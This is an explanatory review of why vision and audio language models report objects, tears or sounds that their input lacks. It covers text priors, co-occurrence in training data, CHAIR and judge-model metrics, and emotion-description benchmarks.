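# Language-prior hallucination in vision and audio language models: why text priors override perceptual evidence

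## How multimodal models combine text expectations with what they see and hear

A multimodal model is a language model that also takes images, video or sound as input and answers in text. Such models sometimes report things that the input does not contain. Given a photograph of a woman with a downcast face and dry cheeks, a model may write that tears run down her face. Researchers call this a language-prior hallucination when the error comes from patterns the model learned from text. In this example, writing about sadness mentions tears so often that the model mentions them whether or not the picture shows them.

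The language prior is the probability a model assigns to a piece of text based only on the preceding words and its training, without the image or sound. Perceptual evidence is what the image, video or sound in the input supports. The tears in the example are an invented cue, which is an absent detail that the model presents as a sign of something else, in this case sadness. An invented cue differs from an invented object, such as a dog that is not in the picture.

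A wrong answer is easier to detect than to explain, because the text expectation may have outweighed evidence that the network had, or the evidence may never have reached the part of the network that generates text. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how the parts of the network are connected.

### From a picture and a recording to words

Most multimodal models share a basic design. An encoder turns the image or sound into a series of vectors (lists of numbers), a projector converts those vectors into the format the language model uses for words, and the language model writes the answer. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) presented LLaVA, a model with this design. LLaVA is old by now, but *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) still uses it as the minimal template.

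*Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes how LLaVA prepares an image for its language model. The software crops the image to a square, resizes it and divides it into a 24-by-24 grid of 576 patches. CLIP, an encoder trained on pairs of images and captions, produces one vector per patch. A projector then maps each vector into the space of word embeddings, the vectors that represent words inside the language model. The resulting 576 "visual tokens" go into the same input sequence as the words of the question. Some visual evidence can already be lost at this point, because the crop may cut off the edge of the scene and a wet streak on a small face may occupy a fraction of one patch.

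The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes a model from Alibaba's Qwen team that first converts sound into a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy each of 128 frequency bands holds, with a new column every 10 milliseconds. A ten-second voice recording produces about 1,000 columns. The audio encoder shrinks them sixteenfold, to 6.25 tokens a second, so the language model receives roughly 62 tokens for the recording and about three for a half-second sob. Its predecessor, Qwen3-Omni, used 12.5 tokens a second. Using fewer tokens doesn't necessarily lose information, since each token is a long vector. The number of tokens probably matters less than what the encoder learned to keep. According to the *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025), 90% of the training data for that model's audio encoder was speech recognition, which uses transcripts that record a speaker's words but not their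 sobs.

Models differ in how they take in sound and video, but the last step is the same in all of them. *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026) describes a model that receives sound both as continuous vectors and as discrete symbols from a fixed set. According to *OmniScope* (2026), models of the Qwen2.5-Omni type handle video with sound by cutting both streams into short time windows and placing each window's picture tokens and sound tokens next to each other.

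In that step the language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it to the text and starts again. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product:

p(answer | image, question) = p(w₁ | image, question) × p(w₂ | image, question, w₁) × …

The model predicts each word from both the image and the words it has already written. The image is therefore available at every step, but how much it affects the prediction depends on what the network learned. Once the model has written "she is crying", that phrase is part of the text from which it predicts the next word.

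### The prior and the evidence in Bayes' rule

Write y for the answer, x for the prompt (the question plus any words already written) and v for the image or sound. The language prior is p(y|x), the probability of the answer from text alone. The full prediction is p(y|v,x). Bayes' rule connects them. The probability that answer and image occur together, given the prompt, can be split in two ways:

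p(y|x) · p(v|y,x) = p(v|x) · p(y|v,x)

Dividing by p(v|x) and taking logarithms gives

log p(y|v,x) = log p(y|x) + log [p(v|y,x) / p(v|x)]

The first term on the right is the language prior. In the second term, p(v|y,x) is the probability of this image if the answer were true, and p(v|x) is its average probability over all possible answers. The ratio is above one when the image fits the answer better than it fits the alternatives, and below one when it fits worse. If the image has no bearing on the answer, the ratio is one, its logarithm is zero, and only the prior remains. *MASS* (Chung, Lim and colleagues, 2025) uses the same decomposition to score how well captions match images, and names the two terms "linguistic" and "association".

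The formula describes ideal weighting, which a network need not compute. LLaVA and similar models output p(y|v,x) directly, and nothing in their design stores the two terms separately or guarantees that the network adds them in the right proportion. Researchers can still estimate the first term by feeding the network an image without content, and treat the remainder as the image's contribution. This remainder reflects how much the image changed the network's output, which may be less than the image justifies.

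Some evidence suggests that networks get the balance between text expectations and perceptual evidence wrong. In *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2023) used pictures of random noise to estimate the probability that models such as BLIP, a 2022 captioning model, assign to a caption regardless of the image. They then divided part of that probability out of the caption's score. This improved the choice of captions even on the models' training data, where a network with correct probabilities would have had nothing to gain. Lin and colleagues conclude that the models had learned biased estimates.

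Chung and colleagues tested OFA, another 2022 model, on 723 grey-scale pictures of fruit and vegetables. They compared the probability of a caption such as "This tomato is gray" with that of "This tomato is red". For a third of the kinds of produce, the natural-colour caption had the higher probability on average. After they subtracted the text term, the grey caption scored higher for all kinds but one. So the grey in the pictures had affected OFA's probabilities, and the text term had outweighed it. However, they estimated the text term with an all-black picture, which is not neutral when the question is about colour.

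### Tears, 9 to 1

Suppose a model has written "she is crying" about a woman with dry cheeks, and the next phrase will either mention tears or say that there are none. The text alone favours "tears" 9 to 1, while the dry cheeks favour "no tears" 4 to 1. Multiplying the odds for "tears" (9 × 1/4) gives 2.25 to 1, so the model has a 69% chance of mentioning tears. In natural logarithms, the same calculation is 2.20 − 1.39 = 0.81.

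If the evidence instead counts 20 to 1 against "tears", the odds become 9/20 and the chance of "tears" falls to 31%. A model that always writes the more likely phrase would invent the tears every time in the first case and never in the second.

Weakening the text odds from 9 to 1 to 1.8 to 1, with the evidence left at 4 to 1, also gives 0.45 to 1, or 31%. The same false sentence can therefore come from a prior that is too strong or from evidence that the network underused, and the sentence alone does not show which. It can also come from a model that weighed poor evidence correctly. If the face is small and half turned away, dry cheeks may really justify odds of no more than 4 to 1. Then 69% is the right number, and the model happened to be wrong without text overriding the evidence.

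Small details seem to be harder for multimodal models. In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) built a four-choice test of which object is present in a picture. GPT-5 (2025) was right 73.6% of the time when the object covered less than 30% of the image and 90.7% when it covered 30 to 60%. Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) improved from 58.9% to 80.7% across the same size ranges.

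### Where the prior comes from

The most obvious source of a multimodal model's text expectations is the order of training. The language part has usually been trained on text long before any images are introduced. Qwen3-Omni's language part, for example, started as Qwen3, an already trained text model, and the Qwen team kept it frozen in the first stage while they trained the encoders to work with it.

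In the main joint training stage, text made up 0.57 trillion of about 2 trillion tokens for Qwen3-Omni and 0.92 trillion of about 4 trillion for Qwen3.5-Omni, roughly a quarter in each case. Earlier training is mostly on text, though, and a language model's habits are well formed by the time the joint stage begins.

Captions add to the language prior because people who describe pictures often pair the same words. Lin and colleagues give the example that "people are cooking in a kitchen" is a likelier sentence than "people are posing in a kitchen", so a model is biased towards the first even when the picture shows the second.

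Some training answers also come from models that had no access to the image or recording. For LLaVA, Liu and colleagues had a text-only version of GPT-4 write 158,000 examples of questions and answers about images. It received only captions and object coordinates, with instructions to answer as if it were looking at the image. Any details it added beyond the captions came from its expectations of what such scenes contain. In 2026, the Qwen team found that Qwen3.5-Omni answered spoken questions worse than typed ones, so they trained it to give the same answer to a recording that it gave to the typed version. This improves spoken conversation, but an answer written from the words alone cannot depend on the speaker's tone of voice.

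### What the prior is good for

Text priors can also help, because pictures are often blurred or partly blocked. A model that has learned from text that kitchens have stoves will make better guesses about a grey rectangle behind someone's elbow. LanP, a 2025 benchmark, tests this benefit with partly hidden objects.

Han and colleagues studied how much useful knowledge about the visual world a model picks up from text before it is trained on images. They call this knowledge a "visual prior", which is broader than the p(y|x) above. They trained more than a hundred models, most with 3 billion parameters, varying the text under controlled conditions, and then gave each model the same short image training. The ability to reason about pictures came mostly from text, particularly code, mathematics and scientific writing. A small amount of text describing how things look was necessary, but adding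 more soon stopped helping. Perception depended more on the image encoder and the image training. When they removed the perception examples from that training, scores fell most for reading text and charts and for general questions about pictures. So a model can learn from text what a crying face generally looks like, but recognising that a particular face is dry depends more on its image encoder and image training.

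Before the normal image training, Han and colleagues gave two 7-billion-parameter models a round of "blind" training on the questions and answers without the pictures. The better model's average over all visual tests rose from 38.6 to 39.6. Scores rose 2.2 points on knowledge questions, which a model can often answer by inference, but fell about one point on tests of reading text and charts, where the answer can only come from the picture. Han and colleagues advise against making blind training standard practice, because a model given no picture should respond that the picture is missing.

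Whether the prior helps on a test depends on whether the more likely sentence tends to be the correct answer. Lin and colleagues point to caption tests whose wrong options are scrambled, such as "a white duck the its wings while in water spreads". A model with no access to the image can find the right caption on these tests by grammar alone, so a high score is weak evidence of visual ability. If the wrong options are sensible sentences, the same preference for common text leads to mistakes.

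### Visual question answering, 2016 to 2018

Researchers encountered this problem before large language models existed. Visual question answering systems of that time took a picture and a question and chose from a list of the most frequent answers, typically 1,000 to 3,000. In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) measured how often a fixed guess was correct on the leading dataset. "Tennis" was correct for 41% of questions that began "What sport is", and "2" for 39% of those that began "How many". For questions starting "Do you see a", answering "yes" without reading further scored 87%, because the people who wrote the questions were looking at the picture and asked about things in it.

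Agrawal, Batra and Parikh (2016), in *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models*, gave visual question answering systems only the first half of each question. For 40 to 49% of questions, depending on the system, the answer was already the same as for the full question. Among questions that were asked about at least 25 pictures, the simplest system gave the same answer for at least half the pictures on 56% of the questions, and its accuracy on these was slightly above its average. Agrawal, Batra and Parikh remark that such behaviour is "in some sense 'correct'", since training rewarded the systems for capturing the statistics of the dataset.

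Researchers then repaired the tests in two ways. Goyal and colleagues paired most questions with a second, similar picture that had a different answer. On this balanced set, the accuracy of MCB, which won the 2016 competition, fell from 60.4% to 54.2%, and that of a network given only the question fell from 48.2% to 41.4%. In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) rearranged the data so that the common answers differed between training and test. For colour questions, for example, the most common answer might be "white" in training and "black" in the test. MCB's accuracy fell from 59.7% to 36.3% on this version.

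A fall of that size shows that the system relied on the statistics of the answers, but not that it extracted clear information from the picture and then failed to use it. The basic system, which combined the question with a single summary of the whole image, fell the most, from 51.6% to 19.7%. Agrawal, Batra and colleagues suggest that the others held up better because they processed images better. When the evidence is weak, the prior has more influence on the answer, as in the tears example.

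Current vision-language models still rely too heavily on language priors. *Understanding Language Prior of LVLMs by Contrasting Chain-of-Embedding* (2025) lists this among their most prominent limitations and adds that tests with altered images have revealed the prior's presence but little about its causes.

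## How invented cues differ from invented objects

Most early tests of language priors asked about objects, numbers and colours. An invented cue is a different kind of mistake. *AVERE* (Chaubey, Pang et al., 2026), a paper on how multimodal models reason about emotion, gives an example. A short video shows a man with a downward gaze, furrowed brows and a slight frown, and the only sound is a steady tone. The prompt asks for a detailed description of the man's emotion "using audio-visual cues". The reference answer is that he looks sad, based on his gaze, brows and frown. It treats the tone as irrelevant.

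The same figure shows a bad answer from an unnamed model. The answer correctly describes the man's sadness, frown and brows, but then adds that he wipes tears from his eyes, that the audio suggests he is crying, and that the square pattern on the wall behind him supports the negative mood. Chaubey and colleagues sort such statements by whether the detail is in the video and whether it relates to the emotion.

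| Detail in the bad answer | In the video? | Relevant to sadness? | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight frown, furrowed brows | Yes | Yes | Supported cue |
| Square pattern on the wall | Yes | No | Spurious association |
| Wiping away tears | No | Yes | Invented cue |
| Sound of crying | No | Yes | Invented cue |

A detail could also be both absent and irrelevant, such as a non-existent bicycle offered as a sign of sadness. The figure has no category for this. Text priors would not easily explain it, since text about sadness is not especially likely to mention bicycles.

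The model described the video with the wall pattern correctly but drew a bad inference from it. In the other example, it drew a reasonable inference from tears that aren't in the video. The introduction to *AVERE* therefore calls spurious associations "reasoning errors" and invented cues "perception errors". Section 3.1 swaps the labels in one sentence, probably by accident, since the section opens by using them as the introduction does.

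"Perception error" here means only that the statement misdescribes the video; the encoder may have worked correctly. Chaubey and colleagues attribute invented cues largely to text priors. In the slides for their conference talk, they give the example that "sad" implies "tears" regardless of the visual evidence. The bad answer is consistent with that explanation but isn't enough to establish it.

Other researchers classify these errors differently. In *EmotionHallucer*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2025) group invented cues with overlooked and misread ones under the term "reasoning cue hallucination". In *Multi-Faceted Evaluation and Mitigation of Emotion Hallucinations in MLLMs*, Zeng, Song and colleagues (2026) divide emotional descriptions into six kinds of claim. Invented cues belong to the three that concern what the model perceived (expression, action and audio), not the three that concern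 what it inferred (instinct, logic and conclusion).

### What triggers the error

Invented objects usually fit the scene. Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026) built a test from this tendency in *When Prompts Override Vision*. For each picture, they calculated which absent object most often accompanies the objects present. One picture of a baseball game contained a bat, a belt, sunglasses, a chair and a person. The best-matching absent object was a baseball cap, so they asked models whether the picture contained one.

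On 3,000 such pictures, LLaVA-1.5-7B (2023) was right about 94.8% of the objects that were present and 91.1% of absent objects unrelated to the scene, such as a statue at the baseball game, but only 54.6% of absent objects that suited the scene. Qwen2.5-VL-7B (2025) scored 94.0%, 97.2% and 81.5% on the same three groups.

An invented cue fits a conclusion rather than a scene. A kitchen makes a stove likely, whereas the word "sad" makes tears likely in any setting. The conclusion doesn't have to be an emotion. *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (2025) describes a similar pattern in four models that answered Italian clinical questions. When the researchers swapped the image and a model kept its answer, it sometimes supported that answer with a contradictory description of what it saw. Several models described heart-trace findings when the image was a blank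 placeholder. A blank image contains no evidence to override, so that case shows only that a model can invent details that support a likely answer.

The order can also be reversed. Zeng and colleagues found that descriptions of emotion tend to start with observations and end with interpretation, and that answers with false observations tended to contain false inferences later. In one example, R1-Omni (2025) described a woman's raised eyebrows and aggressive tone and concluded that she was angry. In fact, she was looking down, her voice was falling, and the correct emotion was sadness. The false cues may have led to the wrong conclusion. However, an ambiguous video could cause both errors independently, and the model may have already favored "angry" before it wrote about her eyebrows.

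### What a cue does in the text

An object in a caption is typically one item in a list, so removing an invented dog doesn't affect the rest of the caption. A cue supports a claim, so if a model cites invented tears as a sign of sadness, removing them leaves the claim with less support. *Believing without Seeing* (2025) gives an example unrelated to emotion, in which a model explains its answer about the time of day by citing invented shadows "suggesting that the sun is at its peak". The time on a clock would settle the question.

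It is less clear whether the model's conclusion depends on the cues it cites. *Journey Before Destination* (2025) points out that a network can get from image features to an answer without using the reasoning it writes out. Zeng and colleagues (2025) found signs of such a gap. Among answers whose logic their evaluator had judged sound, the conclusion was still wrong 53% of the time for R1-Omni and 13% for Qwen2.5-Omni. In the *AVERE* example, the network may have based "sadness" on the frown alone and added the tears because explanations of sadness usually contain them.

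### Checking a frown or a sob

Researchers can check objects against labels. Khayatan and colleagues combined human labels with an object detector, then used two further models to verify the detector's findings. This works reasonably well for a chair but does not help with an averted gaze or an aggressive tone, which, as Zeng and colleagues note, CHAIR and other object-based measures miss. A yes/no question can cover a gesture, but only if the test writer thinks of it in advance. Two models may also justify "anger" with different valid cues, such as a frown and a raised voice.

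Zeng and colleagues instead had the models describe each video freely. One language model splits the description into single claims, and judge models check each claim against the video or the sound. The hallucination rate is the share of claims judged unsupported. For Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025), the rate was 7.0% for claims about facial expressions, 15.8% for actions and 27.6% for sounds. Qwen3-Omni-30B (2025) had a similar pattern, with 6.5%, 15.5% and 23.6%.

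Three experts scored 100 of the samples, and their scores correlated well with the automatic ones (0.84). One of the automatic judges, Qwen2.5-Omni, was also one of the models tested, and its hallucination rate for sounds was 24.8%. If a judge model associates sad faces with sobbing, it may mark an invented sob as real, which would make the published rates too low.

### A correct label with false evidence

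A test that scores only the emotion label would mark both answers in the *AVERE* example correct, because both say the man is sad. Xing and colleagues therefore count false cues separately, whether or not the label is right.

A counsellor who relies on a false report that a client wiped away tears will form a stronger impression than a downward gaze would justify. *Believing without Seeing* warns that people are especially likely to over-rely on explanations when the model has visual information they lack, and gives blind and low-vision users as an example.

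Invented objects can be as dangerous as invented cues, for instance if a model tells a blind pedestrian about a crossing that isn't there. Invented cues pose a particular problem because they can make a conclusion look better supported than it is, and they are harder to notice when the conclusion is correct.

### Where the distinction breaks down

Tears are also physical things, and a dataset could label them just as it labels chairs. A tissue in someone's hand is an object if the text lists what is in the room, and a cue if the text describes the person's grief. Something is therefore a cue because of its role in the text, and an invented tissue could count as either kind of error.

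Co-occurrence doesn't separate the two either. *Causal-HalBench* (2025) attributes object hallucination to objects that often appear together in training. In *The Curse of Multi-Modalities*, Leng, Xing and colleagues (2024) calculated how often the items they asked about appeared in training captions with items that were actually present. Three open models gave more false answers for pairs that appeared together more often. Zeng and colleagues found a similar pattern for pairs of emotion words. (Both *Causal-HalBench* and Leng and colleagues call this a "spurious correlation". It differs from a spurious association in the *AVERE* sense, where the irrelevant detail really is in the video.) So an invented stove and an invented tear may well both come from co-occurrence in the training data.

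The other complication is plain misreading. A glint of light can look like a tear, and a yawn like a sob. Even a system without a language prior could make these mistakes.

The baseball picture shows how hard this is to rule out. Khayatan and colleagues argue that their models' vision was good enough, since the models did well on present and unrelated objects. But ruling out a statue takes less visual detail than ruling out a cap on a player's head. The object detector had also reported a cap in this picture before the later check removed it, so something in the image may look like one. This is a good reason to use "invented cue" only to describe the output, and to treat its cause as a separate question.

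### Where the expectation comes from

Some expectations come from text alone, such as the link between "sad" and "tears". This is the language prior in the strict sense.

Others come from recordings that pair pictures with sound. *AVHBench* (2024) contains a typical pair, a video of a sailboat's bow with the sound of splashing waves. A model trained on many such recordings can learn to report a splash whenever the video shows a boat. Leng and colleagues list common pairings in AudioCaps, a set of captioned YouTube clips, such as trees with birdsong and people with splashing water. *MAD* (2026) shows the kind of error this could produce. Given images of metal duck targets and the sound of gunfire, a model reports quacking.

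Recent models still make this mistake often. In *When Vision Speaks for Sound*, Wen, Mo and colleagues (2026) removed the sound from videos of accidents such as falls and skiing crashes. Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) recognised the silence in only 13.4% of them, and Qwen3-Omni in none. The best model they tested, Ming-Omni-2.0, did so in 54.9%. Gemini was right about every original clip that had sound, but a model that reported sound for nearly every video would score about the same on both sets.

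*Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) examines where such words come from. In one clip, a helicopter flies over a city while the soundtrack contains a crying baby and a child's voice. Qwen2.5-Omni described the helicopter's sound as "clear and distinct". The researchers gave the video and the text Qwen2.5-Omni had written so far to Qwen2.5-VL, a related model that takes no sound. Across their test set, 85% of the words Qwen2.5-Omni used for sounds were among Qwen2.5-VL's top three choices.

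The picture and the preceding words were therefore usually enough to predict what sound the model would report. The text alone may not have been enough, because Qwen2.5-VL was also given the picture of the helicopter. In ordinary clips, which made up half the test set, an accurate prediction doesn't suggest that the model was wrong, because the sound usually matches the picture.

Leng and colleagues (2024) compared the two sources of error by blurring videos shown to VideoLLaMA2-7B. In one video, a hammer was visible but nobody used it. Blurring made the model less likely to report hammering sounds, so the sight of the hammer was driving the error. In another, someone wore tiny shoes on their fingers to ride a miniature skateboard, and the researchers asked whether there were shoes on feet. Blurring made a false "yes" more likely because it weakened the visual evidence against the prior that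 shoes are worn on feet. A model that weighted the prior and the evidence ideally would also behave this way, so the result does not show that text overrode a clear picture. Each comparison also rests on a single video.

The prompt can also create an expectation. Khayatan and colleagues asked "What logo appears on the baseball cap worn by the batter?", which assumes there is a cap. LLaVA-1.5-7B rejected the false assumption in only 6.3% of such questions, although it had correctly denied the same sort of object in 54.6% of direct questions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 81.5% on direct questions to 64.8% on those with a false assumption. The two scores are not strictly comparable, since a model only has to say "no" to a direct question but has to volunteer a correction to the other kind. Questions about emotion can also contain assumptions. One prompt in *AVERE* asks how a character's body language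 supports "their angry state", which gives the model the conclusion before it has described anything.

All of these sources could explain the crying in the *AVERE* example. The word "sadness" makes crying likely in text. Videos of distressed faces often have sobbing on the soundtrack, so the face could suggest the sound. The prompt included a request for audio-visual cues, which implies there was something relevant to hear. Chaubey and colleagues give the link between tears and the sound of crying as an example of a text prior, but a model could learn that link equally well from videos. If the model still reported crying with the picture removed and the words "the man is sad" kept, the face could not be responsible. A prompt without a request for sounds would test whether the request contributed.

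## What models invent in free descriptions

The most direct way to find what a model invents is to let it describe a picture freely and check each thing it mentions. Nobody has to guess in advance what the model will make up, and no leading question can suggest an answer. But a reliable record of what the picture contains is difficult to get.

### Counting absent objects

Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, automated this check with a measure called CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance). It has one version for objects and one for sentences:

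CHAIRi = invented objects / all objects mentioned

CHAIRs = sentences with an invented object / all sentences

The captions of the time were single sentences, so CHAIRs gave the share of captions with at least one invention.

The program looks for 80 kinds of object that annotators had outlined in MSCOCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. It uses a list of synonyms to convert words such as "player" to "person". An object counts as present if an annotator outlined it or if one of the human captions for the picture mentions it. Using both records reduces the number of real objects that the program wrongly counts as invented, because people leave things out of captions and the outlines cover dining tables but not coffee tables.

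One of the test pictures shows a woman with a phone. A 2018 system called Neural Baby Talk wrote "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench." The caption names three listed objects (a person, a phone and a bench), but the picture has no bench, so its CHAIRi is 1/3 and its CHAIRs is 1/1. A second system, TopDown, wrote only that a woman is talking on a cell phone, which scores 0/2 and 0/1. For the two captions together, CHAIRi is 1/5 and CHAIRs is 1/2. The caption with the bench still scored higher on CIDEr, a standard measure of how closely a caption resembles human ones, by 0.87 to 0.54.

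Rohrbach and colleagues found that between 7.4% and 17.7% of captions named an absent object, depending on the system. Four years later, *Plausible May Not Be Faithful* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2022) found a rate of about 10% for models with much more training on images and text. Extra training to raise CIDEr scores often made the problem worse. On pictures of unfamiliar kinds of object, it raised the share of the VinVL Base model's captions with an invented object from 21.2% to 32.1%. Dai and colleagues suspect that this training rewards plausible detail, such as a mirror on top of a chest of drawers.

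### The fork beside the broccoli

Rohrbach and colleagues also looked for the source of the invented objects by comparing each captioning system with two simpler models. The first, an image model, used the same visual features as the captioning system to estimate which of the 80 objects were present, without any text. *Image consistency* is the average probability that this model gave to the objects in question. The second, a language model, predicted each word from the preceding words alone. *Language consistency* is 1/R, where R is the word's rank among the language model's predictions, so a word ranked fourth scores 1/4.

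In one example, a system wrote "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork" about a picture without a fork. The image model predicted bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table. For the last word, the language model predicted fork, spoon and bowl, in that order. "Fork" therefore has a language consistency of 1, and the image model did not predict it. The comparison would have been less informative if the system had written "bowl", because both models predicted it.

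This is fairly good evidence that text expectations produced the fork, because the image model used the same features as the captioning system and did not predict one. However, the evidence comes from a single hand-picked picture.

Rohrbach and colleagues removed parts of TopDown one at a time and scored each version. The more objects a version invented, the more its errors resembled the language model's guesses and the less they resembled the image model's. One system's errors also shifted during training, from resembling the language model's to resembling the image model's.

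This comparison is hard to interpret because most of the removed parts carried visual information. The share of captions containing an invention rose most, from 14.2% to 25.7%, when the removed part was the map of which features were where in the picture. A model should rely more on its prior when the evidence is weaker, so poorly encoded evidence explains the trend across versions at least as well as text overriding good evidence does.

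### Why recent scores look worse

Researchers now run CHAIR on paragraphs instead of single sentences. *HIME* (2026) gives the usual procedure, which prompts the model to describe each of 500 MSCOCO pictures in detail. CHAIRs counts a whole paragraph as hallucinated if it contains even one invented object. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting Hallucinations* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for three open models from 2023 and 2024.

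| Models | Output | CHAIRi | CHAIRs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captioning systems, 2018 (Rohrbach and colleagues) | One sentence | 5.4–12.9% | 7.4–17.7% |
| Captioning models, 2020–2022 (Dai and colleagues) | One sentence | 4.2–7.2% | 8.1–13.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, 2023 (Lu and colleagues) | Paragraph | 13.7% | 51.0% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B, 2024 (Lu and colleagues) | Paragraph | 8.8% | 38.1% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, 2024 (Lu and colleagues) | Paragraph | 9.5% | 44.4% |

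Models' CHAIRs scores became several times worse, while their CHAIRi scores changed much less. Most of the difference arises because a longer text has more chances to include an invented object. If each object that LLaVA-1.5 mentions has a 13.7% chance of being invented, independently of the others, a text with two objects has a 26% chance of containing an invention, and a text with five has a 52% chance. CHAIRs is therefore a poor basis for comparing outputs of different lengths. Neither metric counts omissions, so a model can also improve its CHAIRs score by saying less. These limitations matter when interpreting claims of improvement. For example, *Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that its method reduced CHAIRs from 51.0% to 30.8%, but CHAIRi only from 15.2% to 11.4%.

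CHAIR also scores some sentences incorrectly. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that Qwen3-VL-8B (2025) appeared to invent oranges frequently, but it was mostly referring to the colour. CHAIR counts people as invented if a model calls an empty park a great place for people to enjoy an afternoon, but it doesn't detect the error if a model describes two people where there is one.

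The main obstacle to measuring invented cues with CHAIR is its list of 80 objects. If a model writes "A woman on a bench wipes tears from her eyes," CHAIR checks only for the person and the bench. If both are in the picture, the sentence gets a perfect score whether or not she is crying. Tears and clenched fists are not on the list, and adding them would also require labeling every picture for them. CHAIR can't detect invented sobs or dialogue at all, because it is built on photographs.

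### Descriptions of emotion

To score such details, researchers need a written description of the cues in each clip. EMER, a set of video clips averaging about four seconds, includes these descriptions. Chaubey and colleagues had several models describe the emotional content of EMER clips, then had GPT-4o compare each model's description with the reference. GPT-4o scored invented cues from 1 to 10, with higher scores for fewer of them.

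One clip shows a woman in an argument. According to the reference, she is angry, and she frowns, gestures and speaks in an urgent voice. EmotionLLaMA labelled her emotion as sad and described a woman "with tears in her eyes". VideoLLaMA 2 described her as crying and talking on the phone. The reference includes neither tears nor a phone. EmotionLLaMA wrote "sad" before it mentioned tears, so the word may have prompted them. VideoLLaMA 2 described her as crying without first naming an emotion, which points to a misread face or an expectation that came from the picture.

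Chaubey and colleagues also had 40 people watch EMER clips and read anonymized descriptions by six models. For each clip, the participants picked the description with the most inconsistencies.

| Model | GPT-4o's mark for invented cues | How often people picked it as most inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Chaubey and colleagues' own model (2026) | 6.75 | 4.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 Omni (2025) | 6.21 | 10.1% |
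| VITA-1.5 (2025) | 5.70 | 6.0% |
| EmotionLLaMA (2024) | 5.26 with subtitles, 2.36 without | 68.6% |
| VideoLLaMA 2 (2024) | 4.23 | 15.4% |
| OLA (2025) | 4.22 | 5.6% |

The researchers' own model, which they had trained to avoid invented cues, did best in both GPT-4o's marks and the participants' choices. GPT-4o gave OLA almost the same mark as VideoLLaMA 2, but participants picked OLA about a third as often. They also picked OLA less often than Qwen 2.5 Omni, whose mark was two points higher.

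The likely reason is that GPT-4o had no access to the clips. It was told to lower the mark for cues that were not in the reference, so it could count a true detail as an invention. For the clip of the argument, OLA described the woman's long brown hair, her light-coloured sweater and the daylight from a window, none of which the reference mentions. The participants could check such details against the video.

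In the user study, people picked the worst of six descriptions, which does not show how many details the models invented, and "inconsistencies" could include a wrong emotion. The percentages in the last column add up to 110%, but they should add up to 100% if each person picked one description per clip. Chaubey and colleagues do not explain the difference.

### How far to trust a model judge

A judge model's score can make it look better than it is. *HalluCXR* (Wang and Li, 2026) used a Gemini model to judge whether answers about chest X-rays contained errors, and gave it the radiologist's report for comparison. On 210 answers that people had also checked, the judge reached an F1 score of 0.907. (F1 combines the share of flagged answers that did contain errors with the share of real errors the judge caught, and 1 is perfect.) But people had found errors in 172 of the 210 answers, so a judge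 that flagged every answer would have scored 0.901.

The Gemini judge flagged 34 of the 38 answers that people considered free of errors. Its kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.15. Wang and Li attribute the low kappa to the small number of clean answers. That explanation is fair, but it also means the test gives little reason to trust the judge when it calls a particular sentence invented.

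Zeng and colleagues' comparison with experts suggests that judges with access to the video and sound can do better. The EMER marks are probably good enough to separate models that are far apart, such as Qwen 2.5 Omni and VideoLLaMA 2, but a gap of half a point means little without a check against the clips.

### Does a longer description contain more inventions?

A model predicts each new word partly from the words it has already written, so one invented object could lead to another. Rohrbach and colleagues tested this by blocking the captioning model TopDown from naming absent objects. The blocked and unblocked captions were identical up to the first invented object, and the words after it differed in 47.3% of cases. Inventing a cat sometimes led the model to invent a chair, and inventing a dog sometimes led it to invent a frisbee.

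Inventions also tend to come late. In the one-sentence captions of 2018, the invented object was, on average, the sixth word of nine. Lu and colleagues deleted one sentence at a time from LLaVA-1.5's descriptions and recalculated CHAIRs, the share of descriptions with at least one invented object. Deleting the first sentence lowered it only from 51.0% to 49.8%, but deleting the fifth lowered it to 37.0%, so in 14% of descriptions the fifth sentence contained the only inventions.

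Models may invent more in longer descriptions because errors build up as the text grows, or because they describe the obvious things first and then run out of things to describe. Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these explanations in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, using LLaVA-1.5, Qwen-VL and MiniGPT-4, all from 2023. In one experiment they cropped pictures to about a third of their area, and in another they put two sentences of description into the prompt and asked for other details. Both changes made inventions appear earlier in the answer. They conclude that the need for a complete and coherent answer drives the inventions, rather than length itself.

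The experiment with the added sentences doesn't fully support this. A model that continues from two supplied sentences of description is in much the same position as one that wrote them itself, so its inventions would come earlier under either explanation. Cropping is a better test because it leaves less to describe without adding any text. The cropping results suggest that a shortage of material matters, at least for these models. This failure differs from text overriding the evidence, because the prompt requires more detail after the model has described everything it can recognise.

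Zheng and colleagues also gave the models each picture with five different prompts. On average, only about 30% of invented objects appeared in just one of the five answers. The rest recurred across prompts, so something about the picture kept triggering them, perhaps the type of scene or a shape that the encoder misread.

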